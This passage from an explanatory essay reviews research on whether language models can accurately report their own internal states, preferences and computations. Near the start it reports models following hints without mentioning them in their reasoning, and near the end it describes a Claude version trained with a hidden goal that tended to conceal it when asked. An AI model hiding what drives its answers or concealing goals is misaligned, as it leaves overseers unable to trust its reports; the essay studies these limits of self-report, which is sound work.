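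The weights also don't determine the procedure. A model could calculate a total for each condo and compare the totals, or it could calculate the difference between the condos on each attribute, multiply each difference by its weight, and add up the results. Both methods always lead to the same choice, and a perfect report of the weights would fit either.

### Reports that keep up with changes in behaviour

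Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints, such as a suggested answer, to questions and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed. On new questions, its replies were exactly right 88% of the time.

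Guo and colleagues had made the training examples from the model's original behaviour, but training changed that behaviour, so some of the examples became out of date. Surprisingly, when the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation favoured the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figures were 82% for moral judgements about personal stories and 63% for refusals of requests. A model that had only memorised the training explanations would have favoured the old behaviour. The effect disappeared when the researchers did not limit how far the model's behaviour changed.

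They also trained a model on answers to nonsense questions, without any explanations. About 90% of the time, it could still say how removing a hint would affect its answers to those questions. A similar model that had not seen the nonsense questions did no better than chance at explaining those answers.

Evidence from inside the network supports the same conclusion. The researchers copied activations from one question into another and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model whose behaviour they had left free to change. This suggests that the answer and the explanation depend on some of the same internal states.

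However, each request for an explanation included the original question. The model could have worked out its answer with and without the hint and compared the two, much as Binder and colleagues' models could have worked out the second character. The result is good evidence that a trained model can report how its outputs depend on a named part of the input, but it reveals little about the steps between input and output.

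### Noticing a change inside the network

Other researchers have asked models about their internal states directly. Ji-An and colleagues divided sentences into two groups according to a language model's activations. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels, and it could then label new sentences with some success. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that this didn't require access to the activations. For one way of forming the groups, they trained simple classifiers on the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them, and these did at least as well as the model. When they instead formed the groups using an arbitrary direction in the activations that was unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

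Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by changing a model's activations while leaving the text alone. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to Claude's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude sometimes did, and it rarely reported an injection when there was none.

Singh and colleagues repeated this on open models and added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but didn't change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when they could choose "manipulation of the prompt" as an answer, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injection. Their reports seem to reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. This doesn't show that the models can't introspect, but detecting that something is odd is very different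 from describing how one adds.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) distinguished the information a network contains from what it can report. They gave versions of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences and altered its activations while it processed one of them. They then asked the model which sentence it was processing when the activations were altered, and trained a simple classifier to identify that sentence from the activations. Early in training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

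The model's score also depended heavily on where the alteration was. When the researchers made it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model was right only 37.7% of the time, while the classifier still reached 83.1%. The classifier had the advantage of learning from 288 labelled examples, while the model had none, but the gap still shows that a wrong report is weak evidence that the network lacks the information. A right report may also be weak evidence that the network has a general ability to inspect its own computation. The classifier was right 37.2% of the time even when the network was untrained and its weights were random, so the alteration leaves a trace that is easy to detect without that ability.

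### Correct reports with the wrong cause

A report can be correct even if the state it describes did nothing to cause the report. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a person who has read that people often rely on the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Even if this person hasn't noticed themselves using the heuristic, they may correctly say that they are using it.

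The same could be true of the model that chooses condos for Macbeth. Training might have instilled preferences that cause both the choices and the report. Or it might have instilled the preferences and, separately, a tendency to describe them in a certain way. In either case, the reports would be accurate today. But if later training changed the preferences, the report could be relied on to change too only if it depended on them.

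To test whether a network's report depends on an internal state, researchers must change only that state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, did this with single neurons, whose true values are always known. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to report how active a neuron had been at a particular word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers set the neuron to a new value, the reports were often unrelated to it, especially for neurons in late layers and words early in the text. The text normally determines the neuron's activity, so the model could estimate that activity from the text without reading the neuron.

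Tang and colleagues then also changed the neuron's value during training and trained the model to report the new value. This greatly improved its reports of altered values without making its reports of ordinary values worse. It also helped on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the ability didn't carry over to neurons or layers not included in the training.

Tang and colleagues call a report faithful if it is accurate both on ordinary text and after an intervention. A model could still pass both tests by estimating ordinary values from the text and reading the neuron only when its value is extreme. They found some signs of this. The parts of the network that carried the two kinds of signal overlapped but were not the same, and some parts attended to the relevant word only when the altered value was large. The tests could also miss a real dependence on the neuron if a backup pathway hid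 it.

Changing a preference without changing anything else is harder, because nobody knows exactly where a network stores it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore looked for parts of a network that contribute to both its choices and its reports. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices by imaginary characters, as Plunkett and colleagues had done. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices already fitted the intended weights well (correlation 0.82), but its reports hardly fitted its choices (correlation 0.25). After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

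The researchers then taught a new character to each of these two versions by adding a small set of extra weights, and repeated this for 32 characters. Both versions chose well, but only the later one gave accurate reports about the new characters. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the extra weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. They measured how similar the two patterns were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't.

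As a check, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that, in these models, accurate reports tend to draw on the same stored preferences as the choices.

The method can't yet show whether a particular report is grounded in this way, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but come from a different source than its choices. Even a high score would show only that choices and reports share a source, not that the model can describe the steps from the preferences to a choice.

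### Using a report to propose a rival

These results suggest that even if self-explanations can't confirm a rule, researchers might use them to find rival rules worth testing. None of these experiments showed this, however.

The main reason to count a network's own account as evidence is that some rules are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a model that seems to follow the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" reports that it also answers True to "zyrpluk". The evaluator can check this by testing that one string, although testing ordinary words would never have revealed it. The evaluator doesn't have to trust the model or know what caused the report, so causal bypass doesn't undermine the check.

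A network's report of its own rule can reduce the number of probes an examiner needs, because it gives the examiner one rule to test before testing begins. An examiner who instead picks whichever of many rules fits the results needs more probes to be equally confident.

The random preferences give some idea of how good the proposals might be. If reported and actual weights followed a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that a report correctly identified whether the model favours or dislikes an attribute about 68% of the time. If the errors were also independent, the report would be right on all five attributes about 15% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing. Such reports are far too unreliable to accept without testing, but they are much better starting points than random guesses.

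Claude's account of how it adds counts against the argument. Its explanation was that it carries the 1, which is the first hypothesis any outsider would have tried, so the report added nothing. A plausible proposal can also mislead evaluators if the test is weak. If Llama had given the same explanation, an evaluator might have counted that report and Sutter and colleagues' flexible map as two pieces of evidence for a step the model may not use.

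A bigger problem is that a model's account may leave out the rival rule that matters. The models that Guo and colleagues trained could describe how a hint affected them, but the researchers had told them which hint to consider. An evaluator who has never thought of "zyrpluk" can't ask about it. The fine-tuned GPT-3 in Sherburn and colleagues' tests couldn't even state the simple rules that fitted its labels. Anthropic also describes a version of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked directly, although its activations showed signs of it. A report that mentions no exceptions is therefore very weak evidence that there are none.

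These cases limit the argument to reports that propose something an outsider would not have thought of. Researchers could test whether networks produce such reports by training them with known exceptions to a simple rule. They could ask each network to list inputs on which it might break the rule, and ask an outside model that had seen the same examples of the network's behaviour to do the same. They would then run the network on every listed input and compare how many exceptions each list contained for the same number of inputs. If the networks' own lists contained no more exceptions than the outside model's, there would be no reason to ask the networks.

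The network would probably have an advantage over an outsider with arbitrary rules it had learned from examples, since the outsider could only guess at any rules the examples didn't reveal. Its advantage would probably be much smaller in proposing intermediate steps, because people have written many explanations that a model can repeat.
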